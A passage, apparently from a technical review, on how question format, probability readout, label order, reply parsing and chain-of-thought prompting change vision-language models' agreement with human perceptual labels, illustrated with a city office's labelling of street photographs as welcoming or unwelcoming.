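| A digit for each emotion | The average of the digits, weighted by probability | 0.521 |
| Yes or no for each emotion | P(yes) | 0.527 |

About half of the gain comes from asking one question per emotion, which is possible with any model, and the other half from reading probabilities, which requires access to them. Asking for yes or no instead of a digit added no significant gain. A plain yes or no scored lower than the written list on the full set (0.362 against 0.425) because two levels can't record intensity.

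The gain can also be split into finer resolution and better ordering. A probability can take far more values than the eight levels of a written rating, and it may also put the portraits in a better order. When the researchers forced each model's probabilities into the levels and counts of its own written ratings, the average was 0.478, so better ordering accounts for about 40% of the gain and finer resolution for the rest. Finer resolution is less useful to the city office because its labels have no levels of intensity.

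Much of the improvement depends on the mapping. When Hallmen and colleagues simply multiplied P(yes) by seven and rounded, average agreement was 0.415, against 0.394 for written ratings without mapping, and only two models were significantly above expert agreement. The high scores therefore depend on a set of human ratings for calibration as well as a good question. The mapping doesn't appear to favour models over people, because putting an expert's ratings through it barely raised their agreement with the other experts, to 0.476.

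For a simpler calibration, the office could use 150 of its labelled photographs to choose the probability of "unwelcoming" above which the model flags a street, instead of fixing it at one half. It could set this threshold so that the model flags as many streets as the annotators do, then test it on the other 150 photographs. On the question of whether an emotion was present, such thresholds raised the models' unweighted kappa from 0.380 to 0.458, compared with 0.388 between experts. The 0.458 is an upper bound, because those thresholds used the experts' own rates.

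Reading answers from probabilities is hard to combine with reasoning. Without the "Answer:" prefix, three reasoning-tuned models gave "yes" and "no" almost no probability, because they were about to start a chain of thought. P(yes) was then calculated from two words the models were very unlikely to write next. Hallmen and colleagues therefore report the total probability of the two answers as a check. The check can miss problems, since Gemma-3-4b-it passed it without the prefix but still scored 0.139 lower than with it. If an evaluator reads answers to a direct prompt from probabilities and answers to a CoT prompt from text, any difference in agreement may come from the readout as well as the prompting strategy.

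### A smaller and less consistent gain on photographs

All of these results come from generated portraits. Hallmen and colleagues also used FACES, a set of 2,052 photographs in which 171 people pose anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral expression. The models either named one of these six expressions or answered a yes/no question about each. With the yes/no questions, the most probable expression counted as the answer.

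The yes/no questions raised accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points. Six of the eleven models improved significantly, three had inconclusive results, and two got worse, including Gemma-3-12b-it, which fell by 6.3 points. When the researchers removed the neutral photographs and the neutral option, the yes/no questions lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across ten models.

The results on FACES don't show that the gain on the portraits was specific to generated images, because the task changed too. Answers were scored against the expression the person had posed, not individual observers' ratings, and each photograph had one correct choice, so intensity didn't count. The office's task is similar in that each street gets one of two labels. It also has only one question, so there is no long list to break up. Both suggest a gain closer to the one on the photographs than to the one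 on the portraits.

### Lists and separate questions in image tagging

Asking about one label at a time also helps when the labels are objects. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, compared question formats on COCO 2014, a photograph collection with 80 object categories. An open question ("What objects are in this image?") produced words outside the label set, such as "van" and "banner", so they focused on two formats with fixed options. Qwen3-VL-8B either picked the objects present from a list or answered a separate yes/no question about each object.

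| | Labels given that were correct | True labels found | F1 | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list of options | 65.6% | 94.8% | 77.5 | 1 |
| One question per label | 75.8% | 91.7% | 83.0 | 14 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score. With a list, the model found slightly more of the true labels but added many false ones. Xie and colleagues suggest this happens because each new label in a list depends on those already written, so a model that has named a car and a traffic light may add a bus that isn't there. Separate questions remove that influence. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

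The model doesn't need to answer a yes/no question about every label. When it first picked candidates from the list and then answered yes/no questions only about those, F1 rose to 84.8, higher than with either format alone. This could suit the Montreal form, where some questions allow several labels, but the evidence is about objects, whose presence is a matter of fact. With impressions, extra labels aren't necessarily errors. A person who ticks "Inviting" may also be more likely to tick "Comfortable", and asking about each label separately could remove any such link from the model's answers.

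### The order of the labels

The order of the labels in a list can also matter. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B a photograph and a sentence and asked whether the relation between them was "entailment" (the image shows that the sentence is true), "contradiction" or "neutral". They tested all six orders of the three labels on more than 14,000 items, with the rest of the prompt unchanged and random sampling switched off.

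When the order of the labels changed, the model's answer changed at least once on just over half of the items. The model answered "entailment" 57.1% of the time when that label came first in the list, and 82.7% of the time when the order was "contradiction", "neutral", "entailment", although only about 35% of the items had that label. Accuracy was 44.5% for the first order and 41.3% for the second, so the prompts would seem nearly equivalent to an evaluator who looked only at accuracy.

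Label order can also distort a test of few-shot prompting. With three examples, one per label, the best accuracy was 48.7%, slightly above the best without examples. The prompt that achieved this listed "contradiction" first among both the labels and the examples. Pitta and colleagues suggest that this position offset the model's tendency to answer "entailment". With six examples, the model answered "neutral" at least 70% of the time, and its best accuracy fell to 36.5%. The examples seem to have changed which label the model favoured more than they improved its judgement of the images.

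This result comes from one model, run once per condition, on a task it did badly. Always answering "contradiction" would have scored 38.8%, and the model still reached 36 to 37% when black rectangles replaced the photographs. A stronger model might be much less sensitive to order. Order probably matters most when a model has little evidence, and the side street with the closed shutter may be such a case. The office can easily check this by running each prompt twice, once with "welcoming" first and once with "unwelcoming" first.

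### Replies that contain no usable label

A model may refuse, reach its output limit before giving a label, or give an answer that fits no single label, such as "pleasant but a little empty". How the evaluator scores these replies can change which prompt shows higher agreement. Suppose each prompt is run on the same 300 items. The direct prompt gives 300 readable labels, and 210 match the human majority (70%). The CoT prompt gives 270 readable labels, and 197 match. CoT agreement is 73% if the evaluator excludes the 30 unreadable replies, but 66% if it counts them as mismatches.

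Excluding answers without a readable label is risky because they may not be a random sample. If a model tends to write inconclusive paragraphs about streets that people disagree on, the CoT prompt is scored only on the easier photographs. Scoring both prompts only on photographs where both gave a label removes this advantage, but the result then applies only to those photographs. Hallmen and colleagues checked their results this way because one model's written lists were readable for only 77% of the portraits, and the gain from reading probabilities hardly changed.

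Another option is to ask again. Schuhmann and colleagues' zero-shot procedure discarded any reply without exactly 25 ratings and repeated the question up to 20 times. This selects replies for their form, and they may not be the model's best judgements. It also makes a comparison between prompts unfair if one needs many more attempts than the other.

If a reasoning model runs out of space while it is still repeating the list of options, its text contains a valid label, and a parser will record that label as the answer even though the model never gave one. In the FACES test, MiMo-VL-7B-RL's written replies failed a check for this fault. A count of readable replies would not have revealed it, so the office should read a sample of CoT replies next to the labels its script extracted.

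### How much prompt sensitivity is a scoring fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that text models may be less sensitive to prompts than published results suggest, because the way answers are read can hide what a model would have answered. They tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. First, they used each benchmark's conventional method, such as extracting the answer with fixed rules or choosing the option with the highest probability. Second, they had another language model judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

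On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The language-model judge reduced the standard deviation to about half a point. It also made the rankings of four open models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. This supports Hua and colleagues' view that rigid matching caused much of the apparent sensitivity to templates.

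Hua and colleagues count probability scoring among the faulty methods, while Hallmen and colleagues got their best results from probabilities. The two findings are compatible because some of Hua and colleagues' templates told the model to reply with a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", so the option itself may not have been a likely next token. The "Answer:" prefix and the check on total probability guard against this mismatch.

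The argument covers only part of the problem for perceptual labels. A judge can recognise that "fifty years" and "50 years" are the same answer, but ratings of 3 and 5 are different answers. When Gemma-4-12B-it left Elation out of its list, the reply was readable, but no judge could have recovered the missing rating from it. If a CoT reply about the side street ends with "mixed", a judge that turned it into "welcoming" would be making the perceptual judgement itself. Scoring also can't explain the results on label order, where the model's answers were readable labels but still changed with the order of the list.

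Accuracy can also stay stable across prompt templates while individual answers change, because the changes can cancel out in the average. Human annotators checked a sample of the replies in Hua and colleagues' study, and for 27% of the questions, some templates led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. The figure was 48% on a set of PhD-level science questions. A planner who uses the label for one particular street would still get an answer that depends on the template.

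## What chain-of-thought does to perceptual judgements

Chain-of-thought has roughly the same effect on image tasks as on text tasks. It tends to raise accuracy when a question takes several steps of inference, and to make little difference or lower it somewhat when the answer depends on seeing one thing accurately. However, most of the evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, whereas the city office wants labels that match people's opinions. The main exception is a study of the emotions that pictures evoke.

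### Matching faces

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which CoT reduces performance, starting with tasks that people do worse when they think in words. One was face recognition. People who have described a face can be worse at picking it out afterwards, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

The researchers built 500 problems from computer-generated faces. Each model saw one picture of a person and had to find the same person among five candidates. The four wrong candidates matched the right one in race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description of those features would fit all five. The researchers scored the models against a known correct answer, because they had generated two of the pictures in each problem to show the same person.

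| Model | Direct | CoT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | −14.4 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% | −2.0 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% | −3.2 |

All six models scored lower with CoT, although the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B was not statistically significant. Both InternVL2 models scored below the 20% that guessing would give. Weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so the other four models' scores are much better evidence of how CoT affects a model that can match faces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped only slightly, but its error rate more than doubled, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

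CoT can't have lowered accuracy only because models lost track of which candidate was which while writing about six pictures. To test that explanation, Liu and colleagues replaced the choice among candidates with a yes/no question about whether two pictures showed the same person, and CoT still lowered accuracy. It also lowered accuracy in an easier version of the original task, in which the candidates no longer had to share the same description.

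The same researchers found no significant effect on another visual task. Models saw a drawing of two cups, one empty and one with water in it. They chose which of four marks on the empty cup showed how much water it would need for the water in both cups to reach the rim at the same tilt. Scores ranged from 35% to 42% without CoT and from 31% to 40% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people do better on this task by imagining the cups tilting, which models can't do, so CoT had no such advantage to disrupt. The test could also have missed a real effect. With 100 problems, a difference would have to be about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

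These results show that CoT can make visual judgements worse, but not how often it does, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which they had reason to expect harm. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

### Twelve visual tasks

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *Look Light, Think Heavy*, with six tasks they class as perception and six they class as reasoning. All twelve have correct answers. They tested each of fourteen models without built-in reasoning both with an instruction to answer directly and with an instruction to think first. The table gives the average changes they highlight.

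| Task | What the model has to do | Change with CoT, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Count the objects in a rendered scene | −4.8 |
| Visual grounding | Give coordinates for a box around a described object | −4.6 |
| Knowledge questions | Combine a picture with general knowledge | −3.3 |
| Science | Answer university-level questions with figures | +2.9 |
| Several images | Compare or combine pictures | +4.9 |
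| Mathematics | Solve problems with diagrams | +6.1 |

On logical and algorithmic puzzles, chain-of-thought prompting tended to help larger models, while smaller ones improved little or got worse.

Written steps can go wrong, as one counting problem shows. The scene contained nine objects, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B left two of them out of its numbered list. It then counted the list correctly and answered seven.

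Counting and grounding require a precise value, and a small error makes the answer wrong, so they are not much like deciding whether a street looks welcoming. Jin and colleagues single out no average loss on the other three perception tasks, which covered reading text in images, questions designed to expose hallucination, and a mixture of general benchmarks. Most tasks had only 200 questions, so a change of a few points in a single model could be chance. The averages are steadier, but all fourteen models answered the same questions, and the counting scenes all came from one dataset.

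Training a model to reason did not reliably help either. Jin and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions. The five open-weight models gained little overall, possibly because developers had trained them mostly on mathematics. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved on a range of reasoning tasks, including by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles.

### Fewer returns to the image

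Jin and colleagues also divided each model's chains of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark visual reflection, meaning remarks such as "Let me double-check the image", and verbal reflection, meaning doubts about the argument itself. Verbal reflection increased towards the middle of the reasoning and then declined, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start. In a separate analysis of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, the model's attention also shifted from the image to its own text as the reasoning grew longer.

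This fits the idea that a long chain of thought carries an early misreading forward without correcting it, but the evidence is indirect. A model can use the image without saying so, and it can write "let me check the image again" without getting anything new from it. Attention to the image may also fall simply because there is more text to attend to. Jin and colleagues analysed reasoning about mathematical and logical problems, where most of the later work is calculation and may not require returning to the image.

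They then hid essential parts of the images behind mosaics. The models wrote more remarks of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer. The office should expect something similar when a lorry hides most of the street in a photograph. A CoT reply might mention the lorry and still end in "welcoming" when a person would have ticked "Cannot judge".

### Depth, missing objects and blurred scans

Several studies from 2026 examine when the written steps do harm. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) reports tests of 15 open-weight VLMs and six frontier closed models on two-option questions about depth and spatial relations, each with one correct answer. The effect of a short chain of thought depended on how the model answered without it. Some models relied on shortcuts (for example, a model might treat whichever object is lower in the picture as the nearer one), and writing helped them on scenes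 balanced to make shortcuts unreliable. In other cases, a model's direct answer used a valid visual cue, but the cue lost its influence once the model started to write.

When filler of the same length replaced the reasoning, eight open-weight models stayed within 2.3 points of their direct scores, so the length of the text was not the problem. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. This counts against the simplest reading of Jin and colleagues' result, that a model does badly because the image is too far back in its context and that showing it again would help.

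The model's first written claim seems to matter much more. When the researchers changed that claim to state the true relation, five of six models beat their own direct answers by 14.3 to 34.9 points. This is partly to be expected, because on a question such as "Which object is nearer?" the true relation almost gives away the answer. But it shows that the final answer depends heavily on the written claim, so a wrong claim can hurt performance as much as a correct one helps.

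*See, Think, Use* (2026) describes a similar pattern on BEAF, a benchmark that includes photographs from which an object has been removed. CoT further lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on questions where its perception had already failed, but helped on mathematical problems that needed the diagram. The researchers also tried a more visual intermediate step, having the model draw a box around the object before answering. Its answers nearly always matched the box. If the model drew a box where a removed object had been, it then said the object was there, even when it had answered correctly without the box.

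Poor images make CoT less reliable too. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) tested two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL-Instruct and InternVL3, on increasingly blurred medical images. Accuracy, again measured against correct answers, fell gradually with direct answers and sharply with CoT. Removing the image or replacing it with a black one also reduced accuracy more with CoT. A model that still scores well without an image must be getting its answers from the wording of the question or from how common each answer is, so the smaller drop with direct answers isn't necessarily a good sign. An evaluator can find out how much of a score comes from such guesses by running both prompts once without the images.

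### Thinking on and off in a warehouse

Switching thinking mode on and off has one advantage over rewording a prompt as a test, because the question can stay the same. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for seven models on a subset of questions about images and videos, mostly from surveillance cameras in real warehouses. Logistics specialists wrote and cross-checked the answers, which the benchmark treats as correct. Some questions ask about visible objects and their properties, some draw on knowledge of warehouses, and others ask whether a scene contains a safety risk. Each table cell gives accuracy with thinking off, then on.

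| Model | Visible elements | Warehouse knowledge | Safety risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% → 69% | 71% → 68% | 69% → 77% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 69% → 68% | 72% → 74% | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63% → 64% | 66% → 69% | 70% → 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66% → 66% | 71% → 57% | 68% → 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15% → 12% | 39% → 39% | 50% → 54% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 14% → 10% | 38% → 38% | 62% → 63% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 28% → 30% | 27% → 31% | 65% → 71% |

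Thinking raised every model's accuracy on safety risks, by 4.9 points on average. Accuracy on visible elements fell by 0.7 points on average, and none of the four models that did well on these elements changed by more than a point. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning involved. For a risk question, the model has to observe the scene, match it to a safety rule and draw a conclusion, whereas recognising a forklift doesn't require this series of steps.

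Part of the gain on risks may arise because thinking makes models report fewer hazards, without making them better at telling safe scenes from dangerous ones. Most of the models report risks too readily, and on the full benchmark, always giving the most common answer would score 80% on questions about the operation of equipment and 74% on those about access to restricted areas. Reporting fewer hazards could therefore raise accuracy by itself. Kappa, or separate rates for missed hazards and false alarms, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

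With a small token budget, scores on risk questions fell sharply because the models ran out of tokens before they had finished their replies. Raising the budget above the standard level brought little further improvement. An evaluator who set the limit too low would wrongly conclude that thinking harms judgement, when the scores had dropped because the replies were cut off.

The effect of chain-of-thought is harder to assess in the newest closed models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were tested on the whole warehouse benchmark, but the comparison of thinking settings covered seven other models. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* used the lowest reasoning setting as the direct condition for three closed models. Some reasoning may remain at that setting, so the comparison could understate the difference between answering with reasoning and without it.

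### Video questions that take many steps

More reasoning helps with some questions that are mainly about perception. *PerceptionComp* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,114 five-option multiple-choice questions about 279 videos, each requiring information from more than one moment in a video. A typical question might ask which floor a person was last seen on before dropping the keys to an apartment rather than an office. The viewer has to identify the right keys, find when they fall and then trace the person back. People who could watch a video only once scored 19%, about chance, while experts who could rewatch freely answered every question correctly.

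The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on 500 of the questions. Accuracy rose with each increase. This is good evidence that reasoning helped, because only the budget changed.

The benchmark's other comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning less well. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o, but the two differ in more than their reasoning. The two variants of Qwen3-VL are more closely matched because they come in the same sizes, although their developers trained them separately.

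| Qwen3-VL size | Non-thinking variant, direct answer | Thinking variant, CoT |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 34.1% | 33.8% |
| 30B | 34.4% | 35.7% |
| 235B | 34.0% | 38.2% |

The two variants performed about equally at 8B, differing by about three questions. Only the largest model gained appreciably. The researchers suggest that when a model misreads the video, reasoning may amplify the error, which would make reasoning more useful to models that see more accurately. But accuracy without thinking was the same at all three sizes, so any difference in perception does not show in the direct answers.

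*PerceptionComp* is compatible with the losses on counting and face matching. Its questions combine perception with a search through a sequence of conditions, and written notes help a model keep track of which person or object it is following. Classifying a single photograph as "welcoming" or "unwelcoming" requires no such search.

### Road conditions and a much longer prompt

The largest gain from a prompt that included CoT comes from work on self-driving cars. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to identify road conditions from a list of 232, including types of lane marking, road signs and kinds of weather. They collected ten pictures for each condition and labelled each picture with the condition that stood out most. They measured recall, the share of pictures for which the model's answer included the team's own label. Most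 of these labels were for things that are physically there.

| Prompt | Calls per image | Length of prompt text, in tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat list of conditions | 1 | 1,371 | 0.40 |
| Answer, then check the labels against the image | 2 | 2,793 | 0.36 |
| Five specialist personas | 5 | 2,117 | 0.59 |
| Personas with clearer label names and a taxonomy | 5 | 12,258 | 0.65 |
| Personas with CoT | 5 | 24,460 | 0.73 |
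| CoT in stages, within one prompt | 1 | 23,600 | 0.59 |

Recall rose from 0.40 to 0.73, but more than half of that gain came before any CoT. The persona prompts split the task into five calls, each with its own shorter list of labels. The model acted in turn as an expert on scenery, signs, weather, road markings and conditions that might trigger a fault. The shorter lists may have helped more than the role-play, since asking about fewer things at a time also helped with emotions and objects.

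Adding CoT to the personas raised recall by another 0.14. The instructions also grew more than elevenfold, because they now included criteria for telling labels apart. The weather expert's prompt, for example, defined light, moderate and heavy precipitation, described how to distinguish sleet from hail, and gave an order in which to check for them. Some of the gain may come from those definitions, since clearer label names and a taxonomy raised recall to 0.65 without any reasoning. The single prompt with CoT in stages beat the flat list by 0.19 without needing five separate calls, but it also had long instructions and took the categories one at a time. None of the prompts added only "think step by step" to the flat list.

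Recall can also rise just because a model gives more labels. A model that called all 300 of the city's photographs unwelcoming would find every unwelcoming street and have a recall of 100%. Five experts together can give more labels than one, and under CoT the weather expert could return two when it was unsure. The same bias puts the prompt that asked the model to check its labels at a disadvantage, because recall fell when the model removed a correct label but didn't improve when it removed a false one.

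Even so, Ünal and colleagues show that detailed criteria and structured reasoning can together greatly help models make fine visual distinctions. It is doubtful that this benefit would carry over to the office's photographs, because an engineer can look up definitions of sleet and hail, but the office would have to write its own criteria for a welcoming street. Those criteria would bring the model closer to the three annotators only if the annotators judged streets by the same criteria.

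### Emotions that pictures evoke

Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, come closest to the office's problem. They asked seven models which emotion a picture would evoke in a viewer. The pictures came from five existing datasets and ranged from photographs of people and landscapes to abstract paintings. Most had one of eight labels, such as awe, contentment, fear or sadness. The paper treats these labels as the human responses and uses F1 to score the models' answers against them.

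The researchers compared a prompt asking for a single word with three prompts that involved reasoning. The first asked for an explanation with the label. The second had the model name the emotion evoked by the foreground, then the one evoked by the background, and then decide whether the two were compatible. The third had the model write a caption and reason from it to an emotion.

None of the three prompts changed the average scores much. The foreground-and-background prompt helped only GPT-4o, and the caption prompt brought somewhat larger gains to the LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT models. Both of these families handled the format of the foreground-and-background prompt poorly, so their results may reflect trouble with the format as well as with the judgement. Telling the models to take an optimistic or a pessimistic view had a far larger effect, lowering scores sharply. With a pessimistic persona,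 some models assigned nearly every picture a negative emotion.

This suggests that CoT would make little difference for the office, but the evidence is limited. Six of the seven models were early open-weight VLMs with at most 13 billion parameters, and the seventh, GPT-4o, is now old. The researchers also filled two of the five datasets with pictures that a specially trained classifier had misclassified or classified with low confidence, so the results may not apply to easier pictures.

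The human labels can also be unreliable. Bhattacharyya and Wang point out that many such datasets start from internet searches for emotional keywords, which can return pictures that are related to "fear" but don't frighten anyone. They asked raters to review about 500 of the models' errors. The raters usually preferred the dataset's label when a model had confused a positive emotion with a negative one, but they preferred the model's answer more often than the dataset's when the two labels were close, such as fear and anger. A prompt that changed a model's answer from "anger" to "fear" would therefore have lowered its score if the dataset's label was "anger", even if most viewers would choose "fear".

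## Why reasoning in words can harm or help a visual judgement

When chain-of-thought lowers accuracy on a task such as matching faces, at least four things could be going wrong. The words may be too imprecise to describe the visual difference that matters. The model's attention may move away from the relevant part of the image, or from the image altogether. The reasoning may only justify a label that the model would have given anyway. Or the model may tell the images apart as well as before but become more or less likely to answer "yes". Several of these can happen in the same reply.

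### Words too coarse for the difference

A description leaves out details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact proportions of a face. The image is still in the model's context, so these omissions harm the judgement only if the model relies on the description instead of the image.

Psychologists found a similar effect in people. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a film of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, half of them described the robber and the rest did an unrelated task. When everyone then tried to pick him out of eight photographs, 38% of those who had described him succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. The *Registered Replication Report* (2014) confirmed the effect but found it was smaller. People who described the robber after 20 minutes were 16% less likely to pick him out, and those who described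 him straight after the film were 4% less likely.

Missing detail can't fully explain the effect, even in people. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews experiments in which describing one face also made people worse at recognising another face they had not described. One proposed explanation is that describing something shifts people from taking in the whole to checking separate features, and that this habit carries over to the next task.

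The analogy with models has an important weakness, because the witnesses were working from memory, whereas a VLM still has the image tokens when it answers. Verbal overshadowing is a good reason to suspect that CoT will do harm on certain tasks, and Liu and colleagues chose face matching on that basis. But it isn't evidence about what happens inside a model.

*Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022) is a closer comparison because it avoids the memory problem. Two people were given one photograph each and had to work out, only by talking, whether both showed the same person. Pairs were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for people who could see both photographs. All of the loss came from photographs of different people, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 57.8%. Coarse descriptions would have this effect, because one like "brown hair and a narrow nose" fits many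 different people.

Models, too, can have visual information that they don't express well in words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) taught models that both draw and write to associate made-up names with visual properties such as colours and shapes. The models drew the right combinations, including new ones, but were poor at saying what the names meant. Janus-Pro's best accuracy at this was about 23%, on shapes. The test used names learned in training rather than a picture in the prompt.

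Models sometimes do just as well from a description as from the image, which is evidence against this explanation. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models which of three shapes matched a fourth after rotation and a change of colour or texture. Most of the shapes were irregular outlines with no common name. In one condition, a model described each shape separately and a second model chose from the descriptions alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on plainly coloured shapes but rose from 58% to 68% on textured ones. The descriptions preserved most of what the task needed, and with textured shapes they may have helped by leaving out the distracting pattern.

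CoT still lowered accuracy in Liu and colleagues' easier face task, where the candidate faces no longer had to fit the same description. This is further evidence that coarse words are not the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

### Attention that leaves the image, or scatters within it

When a model processes a token, attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Jin and colleagues observed in one model that more of this weight went to the model's own text as its reasoning grew. That can leave less for the image, so an early misreading may go uncorrected.

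In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three reasoning models at various points in their reasoning and had them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two image-heavy benchmarks, MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2% below its peak. When the researchers put the image back into the context at four points during reasoning, accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. That supports the explanation, but the gain is small, and it was even smaller in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*.

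In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) deleted every image token once a model had written 50 tokens. None of the eight models lost as much as two points on HallusionBench, but Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 51.6% to 27.9% on LogicVista, which tests logical reasoning about pictures. The models apparently took most of what they needed for HallusionBench from the image within those first 50 tokens. If reasoning in words harms perceptual answers mainly because attention to the image fades as the model writes, that harm would have to happen very early. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because a model that had already stopped using the image would lose nothing when the image tokens were deleted.

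Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, looked at where attention falls within the image. They used 1,450 questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, with boxes marking the region that contains the answer. If *V* is the set of all image tokens, *B* the set inside the box and *a*ᵢ the attention to token *i*, their measure is

$$\Gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} a_j}.$$

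A value above 1 means tokens in the relevant region get more attention than the average image token. Across seven models, prompting for reasoning gave lower values and lower accuracy than a direct prompt. Directing the models to the relevant region raised both.

Peng and colleagues measured attention at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. Their result therefore shows that the wording of a CoT prompt can scatter attention within the image, but not that attention moves to the model's own text.

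To test whether the scattering matters, they intervened on attention heads, the parallel attention calculations in each layer of a model. They selected heads that gave the image a lot of weight and concentrated that weight in a few places. Blocking these heads' access to the image cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 86.9% to 40.5%, while blocking the same number of random heads made no difference. They then increased the weight that the selected heads gave to the relevant region while the model wrote its answer. Across four models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in ten of twelve comparisons, by 7.3 points in one and by two points or less in the other nine. It fell by a little over one point in each of the remaining two.

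The blocking experiment shows that the models need these heads. The modest gains from extra weight suggest that scattered attention causes only a small share of the errors. The extra weight might also help a model that answers directly. If accuracy stayed low after attention returned to the right place, something else would have to be causing the errors.

Scattered attention may be appropriate for the city office's question, because whether the side street looks welcoming may depend on the trees, the shutter and the state of the houses together. A question about the writing on a sign, by contrast, can be answered from one small region of the image.

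### Reasoning towards a label already favoured

The image and the question can make a model favour one label before it writes anything. If the model then picks out details that fit this label, its reasoning makes the label look well supported even though the model hasn't tested it. When the annotators chose a different label, such reasoning won't correct the model's answer and may make the model less likely to change it.

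An early result on subjective text tasks fits this account. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) had six language models label texts for emotions or moral values. The prompts contained labelled examples with reasoning written by experts. The researchers then scrambled the examples, pairing each text with a label and reasoning from other texts. The larger models' answers to the original prompts were closer to their answers to the scrambled prompts than to the human labels. Adding reasoning to the labelled examples helped little, except for the smallest model on emotions.

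On the emotion task, human judges still found GPT-4o's reasoning reasonable in 95% of cases with proper examples and 89% with scrambled ones. A sensible-sounding paragraph about a street is therefore poor evidence that the examples in the prompt, or the reasoning itself, influenced the label. But Chochlakis and colleagues used only 100 texts per task and models that are now old. They also showed that the answers stayed close to the models' prior tendencies, not that the models chose a label first and justified it afterwards.

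Later experiments with images count against the strongest version of this explanation, in which reasoning only defends a fixed label. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, correcting the first written claim raised most models' accuracy well above that of their direct answers, which wouldn't happen if the label were fixed. Tian and colleagues also found that accuracy changed as reasoning progressed, so at least some answers changed along the way. It remains possible that the favoured label influences what the model writes first and that the text then determines the answer. For example, a model already inclined to call the side street unwelcoming might begin with the closed shutter.

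### Whether reasoning narrows the spread of answers

Reasoning might also make a model's answers to the same photograph more uniform. That could improve agreement with the majority while hiding which streets divide opinion. If *c* stands for a chain of thought, the probability of label *y* for prompt *x* is an average over all the chains the model might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

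A model may be almost certain of its label after any one chain of thought, but another run may produce a different chain and the opposite label. The spread of labels across runs narrows only if nearly all the chains lead to the same label. If 70% of residents find a street welcoming, a model that labels it "welcoming" on 95% of runs overstates the consensus by 25 points.

Chochlakis and colleagues switched off the random variation between runs, so their results don't measure the spread of a model's answers. To measure it, the office could run each prompt 20 times per photograph with that variation on, then compare the share of "welcoming" answers with the share among residents. For ratings from 0 to 7, it could compare standard deviations. Either comparison needs many more than three annotators per photograph.

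### A threshold that moves

Asking for reasons may lead a model to mention faults in every street and so answer "unwelcoming" more often, even if it gets no better at telling the two kinds of street apart. Suppose the model ranks the office's 300 photographs from most to least unwelcoming, and CoT leaves this ranking unchanged but makes the model flag the top 81 as unwelcoming instead of the top 30. People find 60 of the streets unwelcoming. Precision is the share of flagged streets that people find unwelcoming, and recall is the share of unwelcoming streets that the model flags.

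| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Kappa |
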